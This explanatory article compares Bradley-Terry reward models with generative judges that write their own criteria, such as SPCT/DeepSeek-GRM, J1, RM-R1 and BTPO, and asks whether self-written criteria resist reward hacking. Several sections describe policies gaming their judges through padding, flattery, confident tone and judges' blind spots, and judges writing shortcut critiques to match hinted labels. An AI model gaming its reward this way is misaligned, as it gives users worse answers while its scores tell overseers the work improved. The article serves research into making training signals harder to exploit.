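# Generative and Bradley-Terry reward models, and whether self-written criteria resist reward hacking

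## Reward models, preference data and reward hacking

A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, so that training can make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use reward models, also called judges, for tasks such as advice, summaries and creative writing, where there is no answer key and people cannot rate every response. The older kind of reward model returns a single number. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes its verdict as text. Some generative reward models first write criteria for the query, then criticise the responses by those criteria and give scores. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and at Tsinghua University published the best-known method for training such a judge, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), in April 2025.

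Every reward model makes mistakes, and a language model in training can raise its score by exploiting them. This is called reward hacking. It is an open question whether a judge that writes its own criteria is harder to exploit than one that returns only a number.

### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

For some tasks, a program can check the response by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running code against tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced SPCT in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, point out that high-quality rewards come mainly from such rules and from purpose-built environments with clear conditions. In general domains the criteria are more varied, and there is often no reference answer. For example, a reply to someone panicking about a presentation can be good in many different ways, and no short program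 can judge its quality.

The judge fills that gap in a training loop, which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes step by step. The policy, the language model in training, receives a prompt and writes a response. The judge reads both and returns a score. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop runs over thousands of batches or more. In the standard arrangement, the judge stays fixed while the policy changes, so late in the run the judge is scoring text from a model rather different from the one that wrote its training examples.

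Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the update. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge gives all four responses a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

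Most training runs also apply a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The policy then maximises, on average over prompts and responses,

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is a leash, and it does nothing to correct the judge. In experiments with synthetic preferences, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that its effect on true quality resembled that of simply stopping the run earlier, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

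Developers can also use a judge without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the judge picks the one with the highest score. This can also exploit the judge's errors, because a larger n gives more chances of finding a response that the judge overrates. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no separate judge and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

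### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Scalar judges are usually trained on comparisons, each containing a prompt, a response that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Some projects collect rankings and break them into pairs. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. Lambert reports that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, so the team averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs.

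Most projects keep only which response a rater preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it. Meta added a margin for strongly preferred responses in Llama 2, then removed it in Llama 3 after the gains shrank with scale. The comparisons also leave out the rater's reasons. If raters tended to choose longer answers because those usually contained more of what they wanted, the comparisons alone may not show whether raters were rewarding the content or the length.

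The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. Its original use was in ranking competitors such as sports teams. Suppose that each competitor has a positive strength s, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so one writes s = e^r and lets the network produce r:

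P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(0) is one half, so two responses with equal scores are a coin toss. To fit the model, training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one comparison is

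loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of sigmoid(1.0) = 0.731, and the loss is −log(0.731) = 0.313. Had the rater chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313, and training would have changed the two scores much more. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference, and so the probability and the loss, unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score of 12 is therefore good or bad only relative to the scores of other responses. Since raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, the data don't tie the scale for one prompt to the scale for another. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score.

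The network that produces r is a language model with its output layer replaced. A language model turns a text into a long vector of numbers, its final hidden state, and the output layer uses this vector to predict the next word. A scalar reward model instead has a small linear layer, the "linear head", that maps the hidden state at the last token of the response to a single number, r. Training adjusts the linear head, and usually the rest of the network too, to lower the loss above.

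Reward modelling differs from ranking teams because each response typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot arena, where users' votes ranked 130 models on more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison is far too little to estimate a separate strength for each response, and such estimates would be useless for responses the policy has not written yet. The reward model therefore has to compute the score from features of the text, and it gives a new response a high score when its features resemble those of responses that raters chose. This makes a scalar reward model usable during training, but it also makes the model open to exploits.

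Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry formula is convenient but not necessary. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves the ranking of responses, and therefore the winner of best-of-n sampling. An ordinary classifier trained to tell chosen responses from rejected ones can do the same job, so a scalar judge need not be a Bradley-Terry model. The argument applies less neatly to GRPO, where the spacing between scores affects the size of the updates.

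### Kinds of judge

Liu and colleagues classify judges by their output and by how they score. A scalar judge returns only a number; other papers, including *RRC* (2026), call this kind discriminative. A semi-scalar judge writes a critique and also returns a number, but not as text. A generative judge returns only text, and a simple program extracts the verdict from it. Any of these can be pointwise, giving each response a score, or pairwise, choosing between responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that pointwise scoring suits uses that need a separate value for each candidate, while pairwise scoring suits rankings.

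The table gives an example of each combination. PairRM is a scalar judge that reads two responses and returns one number, whose sign shows which one it prefers. CLoud writes a critique of a response and then scores it with a linear head. "LLM-as-a-judge" means prompting a language model to compare two answers and name the better one. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that SPCT produces, writes a whole number from 1 to 10 for each response.

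| Output | Scoring | Example | What it accepts | Can sampling it again change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | Bradley-Terry reward model | One response or many | No |
| Scalar | Pairwise | PairRM | Two responses | No |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | CLoud | One response or many | Yes, but the number varies little |
| Semi-scalar | Pairwise | Probability of the word that names the winner | Two responses | Yes, if the judge samples a critique first |
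| Generative | Pointwise | DeepSeek-GRM | One response or many | Yes |
| Generative | Pairwise | LLM-as-a-judge | Two responses | Yes, the choice can flip |

When a judge's verdicts can vary between samples, a developer can draw eight or 32 judgements of the same responses and add up the scores, in the hope that the errors partly cancel. A scalar judge gives the same score each time, so resampling it doesn't help. CLoud falls between the two, since Liu and colleagues found that its critiques varied a good deal between samples while its scores hardly changed.

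Bradley-Terry reward models and DeepSeek-GRM are both pointwise, meaning they give each response its own score. A Bradley-Terry model reads one response at a time, so a response's score cannot depend on the other responses. DeepSeek-GRM reads all the responses together before it writes anything, so the same response may get a 7 among weak responses and a 5 among strong ones.

Reward models also differ in how much computation they need. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that the work of pairwise comparison grows with the square of the number of responses. Scoring 16 responses individually takes 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Writing a critique also takes far longer than computing one number. Liu and colleagues list this inefficiency first among the limitations of their own judge because it hinders large-scale use in a training loop.

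### Three differences inside one comparison

A reward model can be both Bradley-Terry and generative, or neither, though papers often contrast the two. Bradley-Terry is a statistical model of preferences that relates scores to the probability of a choice, while "generative" describes the form of a judge's output. Several recent systems mix them. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a judge that writes out its reasoning and then passes it to a scalar head, with a loss that reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses. *GRAM* (2025) has a language model read two responses and predict a single label for the better one. Its output is generative in form but includes no written reasoning, and with softened training labels its objective amounts to a regularised Bradley-Terry loss. *IRPM* (2026) aims to train a pointwise generative judge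 from pairwise preferences alone, the kind of data Bradley-Terry models learn from.

A typical Bradley-Terry judge and one trained with SPCT differ in several design choices. If the SPCT judge turns out harder to exploit in an experiment comparing the two, at least three of those differences could be responsible.

- The judge writes text before it scores. CLoud does this and a plain Bradley-Terry model does not. The text gives the judge room to check a claim or work through a calculation, whether or not it ever names a standard.
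- The judge applies explicit criteria. These can come from outside. The best-known LLM-as-a-judge prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length, whatever the question. The judge in *RewardAnything* follows whatever principles its user states in plain language. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, usually fixed before the policy's training begins.
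- The judge writes the criteria itself, for each query, while it is scoring. DeepSeek-GRM works this way. So does the pairwise judge in *RightDiff* (2026), which looks for the differences between two responses, derives a rubric from them, evaluates the responses on each criterion and then decides.

Each item on the list builds on the one before, which is why the literature so easily conflates them. A judge that writes its own criteria also has explicit criteria and writes text before it scores, but a judge can write text without explicit criteria, or use criteria from another source. This makes it possible to test each property separately. Comparing CLoud with a Bradley-Terry model that has the same base model and training data tests the effect of writing text. Testing the effect of criteria requires two judges that both write critiques, only one of which works from a list. Testing the effect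 of self-written criteria requires comparing a judge that writes its own with one that gets good criteria from elsewhere. Without that last comparison, an experiment can show that the combination works, but not that it works because the judge wrote the criteria itself.

Other design choices tend to change at the same time: how many judgements are drawn per response, whether scores are whole numbers or fine-grained, and whether the judge sees the rival responses. These can also affect a training run, and few experiments hold all of them fixed.

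### Reward hacking and over-optimization

The policy is trained to raise a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the developers want, which nobody can measure directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between true value and proxy reward the "proxy gap". Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits this gap, raising the proxy reward through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task better.

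Length is a common target of reward hacking. A judge might score an answer by its real quality on a ten-point scale plus one point for every 200 words, because long answers did well in its training data. If someone asks how to restart a router, a clear 100-word answer with a quality of 6 scores 6.5. Padding it to 600 words with background, caveats and a summary makes it slightly worse to read, lowering its quality to, say, 5, but raises its score to 8. Training then makes the padded answer more likely. This can happen without any instruction to waste the reader's time or any awareness of doing so in the policy, because the update favours whatever scored well.

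Wang and colleagues call this feature-level exploitation and describe it as the most common form of reward hacking. Flattery, an authoritative tone and heavy formatting can be exploited in the same way, because they all correlated with human approval in the training data and are easier to produce than better reasoning. The survey also describes policies that exploit a judge's particular biases and blind spots, and it lists LLM-as-a-judge and rubric grading among the settings where this occurs. A generative judge that favours confident prose can therefore be exploited much as a scalar one can, though it remains an open question how much optimisation that takes and how far quality drops.

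To detect reward hacking, researchers compare the proxy reward with scores from a reference evaluator, a stronger or independent judge that the policy is not trained on. Some papers call this evaluator "gold". The proxy reward is not enough by itself because it also rises in healthy training, and length is not enough because some questions deserve long answers. Human raters would be the natural choice of evaluator, but they are expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. In that setup the reference evaluator is right by definition. Most later studies use a strong language model to stand in for real human preferences, and it can make the same errors as the proxy. If both overrate padding, a policy that learns to pad its answers will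 appear to be improving.

Over-optimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the reference evaluator's score stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy may receive high proxy rewards even on new prompts, because it has learned the wrong task well.

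This also limits what benchmarks for judges can establish. They usually measure static accuracy, or how often a judge picks the response labelled better from a fixed set. But strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the judge's training data, and Wang and colleagues argue that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score for such responses. The length-biased judge above could do very well on a test set where the better answer is usually longer, but its accuracy there would be a poor guide to what happens once the policy has learned to pad its answers.

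## How a reward model that writes its own criteria works

Liu and colleagues applied Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT) to Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and called the resulting judge DeepSeek-GRM-27B.

### From query to score

The judge receives the conversation, which ends with the user's query, and all the candidate responses. The prompt, which the paper prints in full, also contains four general criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. Each has score bands. For usefulness, a 9 or 10 means the response is comprehensive and accurate and fully addresses the issue, while a 1 or 2 means it is irrelevant or wrong. The judge must then write further criteria specific to the query, assign a weight to each, analyze the responses step by step, and give each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

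The judge adds its own criteria to a short list that the researchers wrote, which is the same for every query. It first writes the specific criteria and their weights, then compares the responses, and finally gives the scores in a box, such as "8, 9".

With x for the query and y₁ to yₙ for the responses, the process has two stages:

criteria ~ p_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

critique ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, criteria)

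The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", and θ stands for the model's weights. Both lines have the same θ because one model writes the criteria and then the critique as a single text. The criteria influence the critique because they are already in the text when the model writes the critique. Since both stages are random, a second run on the same responses can produce different criteria, critiques and scores.

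The responses appear in both the first and second lines, so the judge writes its criteria after reading the responses it is about to grade. This might let it catch a problem that criteria written in advance would miss, but it might also write criteria that happen to favor whichever response made the better first impression.

In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience, with explanations in analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM-27B wrote four criteria for judging two responses: depth of analogies and metaphors (30%), comprehensiveness of the core information (30%), clarity and organisation (20%), and engagement and appeal (20%). Its critique described both reviews as comprehensive but the second one's analogies as deeper and more creative, and it scored them 8 and 9. The second was also labelled as the better response, but a Bradley-Terry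 reward model built on the same base model scored the first higher, at 0.47 to 0.32. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where the Bradley-Terry model "could be hacked or biased" and the generative one is more robust. One pair of fixed responses and a one-point margin are weak evidence for that claim, especially as the example involves no policy trained against either reward model.

No program applies the weights that the judge assigns to its criteria. In a coding example, the judge gave 40% of the weight to the correctness of the calculation and 20% each to base cases, loop logic and output format, but then scored the responses on the four general criteria from the prompt instead. It gave both responses 8 for instruction adherence, 7 for usefulness, 8 for level of detail and 9 for relevance, and then wrote an overall score of 8. In another judgement of the same pair, it gave 8, 6,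 8 and 8 on these criteria and an overall score of 7. The judge generates the overall score in the same way as any other word, and the score need not follow from the criteria above it.

The paper also includes an example in which the judge fails. A user complains that the "real time" cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. One response admits that it has no access to live data and explains where to find it, while the other supplies a new table of prices. The judge wrote six criteria and gave the most weight, 30%, to the accuracy of the real-time prices. In its critique, it called the table's prices accurate, although it could not check them, yet it still scored the response without prices higher, 7 to 5. This counts as a failure because the label favours the response with the table. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the judge's inability to apply criteria such as real-time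 accuracy, and perhaps to unbalanced weights. Some readers would agree with the judge's preference and consider the label wrong.

### Training the judge

A language model can write criteria without special training, but those criteria are often not very useful. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues found that criteria helped more when they kept only those that led to correct verdicts. SPCT is a two-stage training method that is meant to build that selection into the judge.

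The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, mainly teaches the judge, Gemma-2-27B, to write criteria and critiques in the right format. DeepSeek-V2.5, a much larger model, judged each set of responses three times. The researchers discarded every judgement in which the labelled best response did not score highest. They also discarded any query that DeepSeek-V2.5 judged correctly all three times, because it was too easy to be useful for training. They mixed the remaining 186,000 examples with about 1.07 million general instruction examples and trained the judge to imitate the mixture.

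For some queries, the larger model rarely or never reached the right verdict in its three attempts. To get usable examples from these, the researchers added hinted sampling. They stated at the end of the prompt which response was best, sampled one judgement, and kept it if the scores agreed with the label.

A judge given the hint only has to justify an answer it already has, rather than work out which response is better. Liu and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes took shortcuts in critiques written with a hint, especially on reasoning tasks. For instance, given two solutions to a maths problem and told that B is correct, a model can write that B's reasoning is sound without checking it. The scores match the label, so the example passes the filter, and fine-tuning then teaches the judge to write such critiques even without a hint. Average benchmark accuracy after this stage was 68.8%.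 It fell to 68.0% when the researchers left out the hinted examples and to 67.4% when they left out the unhinted ones. They suggest that the shortcuts may explain why the hinted examples helped less, though the difference is small.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the judge has to reach its verdicts without hints. This stage trains the judge with GRPO, the algorithm that developers also use to train policies. For each query, the judge writes four judgements. A judgement earns +1 if it scores the labelled best response higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise, including when there is a tie for first place. If three of the four judgements are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

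Some training examples contain only one response. These come from questions with checkable answers, and the judge must give a 1 to a correct response and a 0 to an incorrect one.

Unlike some similar methods, SPCT gives no reward for following the output format. It uses a fairly strong KL penalty to keep the judge close to its starting point. The researchers tried four values of the penalty's weight, β, from 0 to 0.08, and found the largest the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, the judge tended to collapse on a few benchmark categories, such as ordinary chat, and to become biased towards other domains. This stage used 237,000 examples and took 15.6 hours on 128 GPUs. It made the judge's outputs much longer on reasoning tasks, barely longer on chat and slightly shorter on safety.

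The reward of +1 or −1 depends only on the scores and the label, not on whether the criteria or the critique are sound. GRPO also gives the same advantage to every word of a judgement, so a correct verdict makes the criteria and critique before it more likely too, whatever their quality. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and the better response warns against it and is also longer. A judgement that puts safety first and one that puts length first both earn +1. If a third judgement has excellent criteria but misreads a sentence and picks the wrong response, it earns −1, and training makes its criteria less likely.

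Over many examples, training should favour criteria that help the judge predict the preference labels. If raters tended to choose longer answers, a criterion that favours length will help, whether the judge writes it as "length", "thoroughness" or "comprehensiveness". Liu and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry baseline on the same preference data, so both judges could learn the same biases.

The reward also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores. If the first response is the better one, scores of 10 and 1 earn the same +1 as scores of 6 and 5. With more than two responses, the order of those below the top doesn't affect the reward either. The gaps and the order both matter when a developer uses the judge to train a policy with GRPO, but the judge's own training never directly rewards it for getting them right.

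### Voting and the meta reward model

To combine k judgements of the same responses, a developer adds up the scores:

total for response i = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ

The model writes a separate set of criteria for each judgement. Liu and colleagues also shuffle the responses each time, since a judge may favour whichever comes first. One judgement can give a response only ten scores, but the sum of eight judgements can be any whole number from 8 to 80, which makes ties less likely. The researchers' intuition is that each criterion acts as a perspective on the responses, and that many perspectives may reflect real quality more accurately. Adding the scores helps with errors that differ between judgements, but if the judge overrates confident prose every time, that error remains in the total.

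Suppose the judge scores responses A and B three times, giving (7, 6), (5, 8) and (8, 5). The totals are 20 for A and 19 for B, so A wins. A scores higher in two of the three judgements, but the (5, 8) judgement nearly reverses the result. If that judgement came from a misreading, it would be better to drop it, and A would then win by 15 to 11.

SPCT uses a second model, the meta reward model, to decide which judgements to drop. This model reads the query, the responses, and one judgement with its criteria and critique, and returns a rating. A high rating means the judgement is probably correct. The developer keeps the highest-rated judgements, by default half of them, and adds up only the scores that those judgements gave the responses.

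Another example from the paper shows the vote on real outputs. The task was to write a JavaScript function for a number sequence. Response 2 was correct, while Response 1 added an extra term.

| Judgement | Response 1 | Response 2 | Rating from the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Total of all three | 20 | 27 | |
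| Total without the first | 12 | 19 | |

The first judgement contained a false criticism, that both functions had an error, and the meta reward model rated this judgement far below the others. The filter doesn't change the winner here, because Response 2 wins with or without the first judgement.

The meta reward model is a scalar model, so it gives no reasons for its rating. It learns from judgements labelled correct or incorrect rather than from comparisons, so it isn't a Bradley-Terry model. Its training data combine unhinted judgements from the first stage with new ones from DeepSeek-GRM-27B, so that it also trains on the kind of text it will later rate. Its labels have the same limitation as the judge's reward, because a judgement counts as correct if it picked the labelled best response, even if the critique is nonsense.

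The meta reward model complicates the comparison between generative and scalar judges because it is a scalar model that filters the generative judge's output. It also takes the policy's responses as input, so a policy trained against the full system could exploit errors in the judge, the filter or both. If an experiment found the filtered system hard to exploit, that would be evidence about the two models combined.

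### Costs

Written judgements are slow, though Liu and colleagues note that a developer can run eight of them in parallel without adding much delay. Each one still takes computing power, and a policy in training produces many responses. Liu and colleagues suggest writing and storing the criteria in advance, then generating the critiques in a separate step. If developers wrote the criteria before seeing the responses, the stored criteria would work much like an ordinary rubric.

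The other drawback is lower accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code, where DeepSeek-GRM-27B did worse than the scalar models trained on similar data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a scalar model may pick up hidden features of reasoning problems and their solutions, while a generative judge must reason well enough to examine the solution itself. Giving the judge the correct answer raised its accuracy on one set of such tasks from about 60% to over 90%. Developers can't do this for open-ended tasks, where they most need a judge, because those tasks have no correct answer to supply. The researchers also propose giving the judge tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine.

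All the experiments in the paper score fixed responses. Liu and colleagues leave the use of their judge for training policies to future work.

### Earlier methods

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* sorts criteria-based judges by whether people, another model or the judge itself writes the criteria. Timing also matters, because the responses can influence any criteria written after the judge has seen them.

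In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, people write the criteria in advance, and a language model rather than human raters gives feedback on responses based on them. Sparrow (2022) and Rule-Based Rewards (2024) also use written rules in training, for particular areas such as safety. Liu and colleagues object that such lists are limited in scope, potentially biased and inflexible, and offer SPCT as a way to automate writing the criteria. However, developers can read and correct all of a fixed list before training begins, which they can't do with criteria that a judge writes afresh for every set of responses.

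Critique-out-Loud, or CLoud (2024), writes a critique before a linear head produces the score, but it uses no explicit criteria. It is trained to imitate critiques from a stronger model, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. Liu and colleagues reproduced it with two copies of Gemma-2-27B, one to write the critiques and one to produce the scores.

Two other approaches from 2024 dropped the linear head. Generative verifiers write some reasoning, then use the probability that the next word is, for example, "Yes" as the score. GenRM used DPO to train a judge on pairs of better and worse reasoning texts, and could take a majority vote over several samples. Both approaches wrote text before scoring and could benefit from repeated sampling, but neither depended on a list of criteria for each query. They also needed good reasoning examples, often from a stronger model. The judges of 2025 reduced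 that need by using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

### J1 and RM-R1

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, with no human preference labels. For the 17,000 chat prompts, a language model slightly altered the user's request and answered the altered version. That answer became the rejected response because it answered the wrong question. For the other 5,000 prompts, which were maths problems, the rejected responses were incorrect solutions. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Labels made this way avoid the biases of human raters, but the rejected responses cover a narrower range of faults than real responses have.

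J1 shows that a judge can learn to write its own criteria even when the prompt format doesn't require them. Given a simple prompt to think before judging, it learned to outline evaluation criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses against that answer. A prompt that required it to plan the evaluation and then carry out the plan gave similar accuracy.

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared pairwise and pointwise versions of their judge. Even with a reward for consistency, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise version changed its verdict on about 29% of the pairs in one benchmark when the order of the responses was swapped. The pointwise version scores each response separately, so order can't affect it, but it gave both responses the same score in about 9% of the pairs.

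*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that classifies each query as "chat" or "reasoning" and writes criteria only for chat queries. For a reasoning query, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For a chat query, it writes a rubric, weights each item, justifies the weights and then compares the responses. When a user asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave 40% to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness, on the grounds that correct information is crucial for medical questions. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM-27B, it names the better response and gives no scores.

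The training again has two stages. First, a stronger model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet explains why the labelled response is better, and the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations. The stronger model is given the label, as in hinted sampling, so its explanations could contain the same kind of shortcut. The second stage is GRPO, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Based on a single worked case, the sickle-cell answers, Chen and colleagues report that a judge trained without the first stage paid attention to superficial features, such as how many symptoms were listed, while the full version checked whether the symptoms were right.

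### Separate models for writing criteria

In several methods from 2026, one model writes the rubric and another applies it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a rubric generator that sees only the prompt and a judge that uses the rubric to compare two responses. Training rewards both models when the judge's choice matches the label. Since the generator never sees the responses, a policy can't write a response that influences the criteria in its favour. But the rubric also can't address a fault that only becomes apparent in the responses.

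*CDRRM* (2026) relies more on imitation. Its rubric generator learns from a larger teacher model, and its judge learns to write a justification based on the rubric before it chooses a response.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a method for long research reports that also rewards the rubric itself during training. The main reward is for agreement with human preferences, with smaller rewards for the rubric's format and for its quality, as rated by a language model. The quality reward, which SPCT lacks, provides a check on the criteria, but it depends on another model's judgement.

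*C2* (2026) addresses the risk of bad criteria by including them in the judge's training. Its roughly 14,000 training examples include preference pairs with no rubric, with a helpful rubric and with a misleading one. Bad criteria are a practical risk, since self-written rubrics lowered the accuracy of a comparison judge that had learned to reason without them.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) uses an unmodified language model as the judge and gives it a "meta-rubric", a plain-text document of general principles. Guided by these principles, the model chooses and weights criteria for each pair of responses. A separate procedure improves the document without training the judge. Developers can read the general principles in advance, as with Constitutional AI, but the specific criteria still vary from case to case.

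### A reasoning judge with a Bradley-Terry objective

SPCT, J1 and RM-R1 all treat a preference label as the answer to a test question, which the judge gets either right or wrong. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that this discards the main strength of the Bradley-Terry model, which is that it assigns a probability to each preference. Their method, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), trains a judge that reasons in text but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula.

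The judge reads one response and writes its thoughts about the quality. The next prompt then poses a question such as "Is this response good?", and the score is the probability that the judge would answer "Yes". This score takes the place of the competitor's strength in the original formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Yes(A) / (Yes(A) + Yes(B))

Here Yes(A) is the average probability of "Yes" over all the reasoning texts the judge might write about A. The average is necessary because the preference data record only the raters' choices, not their reasoning. The reasoning is therefore a latent variable, meaning that it affects the outcome but nobody observes it.

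In practice, BTPO estimates the average from four texts per response. Suppose raters preferred A. The probability of "Yes" after each of the four texts is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for A, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for B. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the judge's probability for the raters' choice is 0.75, and the loss is −log(0.75) = 0.288.

The update then depends on two weights. The first applies to the whole pair and equals the probability the judge assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.25 here but would be 0.75 if the averages were swapped, so training concentrates on the pairs the judge currently gets wrong. The second applies to each text and equals its share of the total "Yes" probability for that response. For A, the text with 0.9 has a weight of 0.9/3.0 = 0.30, and the text with 0.6 has a weight of 0.20. Training favours texts that led to a confident "Yes" for the preferred response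 and discourages those that did so for the rejected one.

Feng and colleagues compared BTPO with plain Bradley-Terry models and with judges trained by GRPO, using four small base models. BTPO had the highest accuracy throughout, and the GRPO judges were substantially less accurate than the plain Bradley-Terry models. The table gives the results for three judges based on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

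| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTPO | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |
| Pairwise judge trained with GRPO | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Published RM-R1 model | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |

The comparison may be unfair to the judge trained with GRPO, which had no preparatory fine-tuning stage, unlike those from SPCT and RM-R1. That can't fully explain its result, since the published RM-R1 model had one and scored no better overall, even after further training on the new data. The weight on each pair seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers removed it from a 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on maths fell from 81.6% to 62.1%.

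BTPO is another judge that fits both labels, and its results suggest that the training objective can affect accuracy even when the judge writes reasoning under both objectives. If an experiment finds a difference between a "Bradley-Terry" and a "generative" judge, the difference may therefore come from the objective and not from the written text. BTPO's judge writes free-form reasoning without a required list of criteria, so its results don't show what self-written criteria would add.

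## What theory predicts about robustness

A search of the literature turned up no theorem on whether self-written criteria make a judge harder to exploit. The arguments on both sides are informal, and the nearest formal results concern simpler judges that write no criteria. Those results still help show which claims about robustness follow from how a judge works and which only experiments can settle.

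### The case for self-written criteria

Criteria that a generative reward model writes for each query should leave the policy fewer irrelevant features to exploit. A Bradley-Terry model learns one scoring function from preferences over many kinds of query, so a feature that raters liked on average, such as length, can raise its scores where it doesn't matter. If someone asks what year a treaty took effect, a generative model that first writes "gives the correct year" is less likely to reward three paragraphs of background.

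However, a scalar judge also takes the query as input, and it can learn that length matters for an essay but not for a date. The argument holds only if written criteria do this better than a scalar model's weights, which is an empirical question. The preliminary test by Liu and colleagues suggests that writing criteria is not enough. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better response 76.1% of the time without criteria and 75.9% with its own. Gemma-2-27B, before any training as a judge, improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on the same set when it used its own criteria, but fell from 56.1% to 55.8% on an instruction-following benchmark. Its scores rose to 68.0% and 57.3% with criteria from GPT-4o that the researchers had filtered, using the labels, to keep those that led to correct verdicts. These last two figures show how much good criteria could help, but a judge without the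 labels may not come up with such criteria.

The case also assumes that a score tied to stated reasons depends less on surface cues. If the judge has to write that the second step of a proof is wrong, a confident tone should count for less. This holds only if the reasons determine the score. The responses are still in the judge's input when it writes the score, so they can also influence it directly. A judge could favor the more polished response from the start and write a critique to match. Researchers can test how much the score depends on the reasons by editing a critique and checking whether the score changes.

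When the judge's weights stay fixed during the run, as is standard, sampling new criteria each time adds noise to the reward but doesn't give the policy a moving target, although supporters could argue that it does. For a given query and set of responses, each possible list of criteria has a fixed probability, so each response has a fixed average score. The policy's updates follow that average over thousands of batches.

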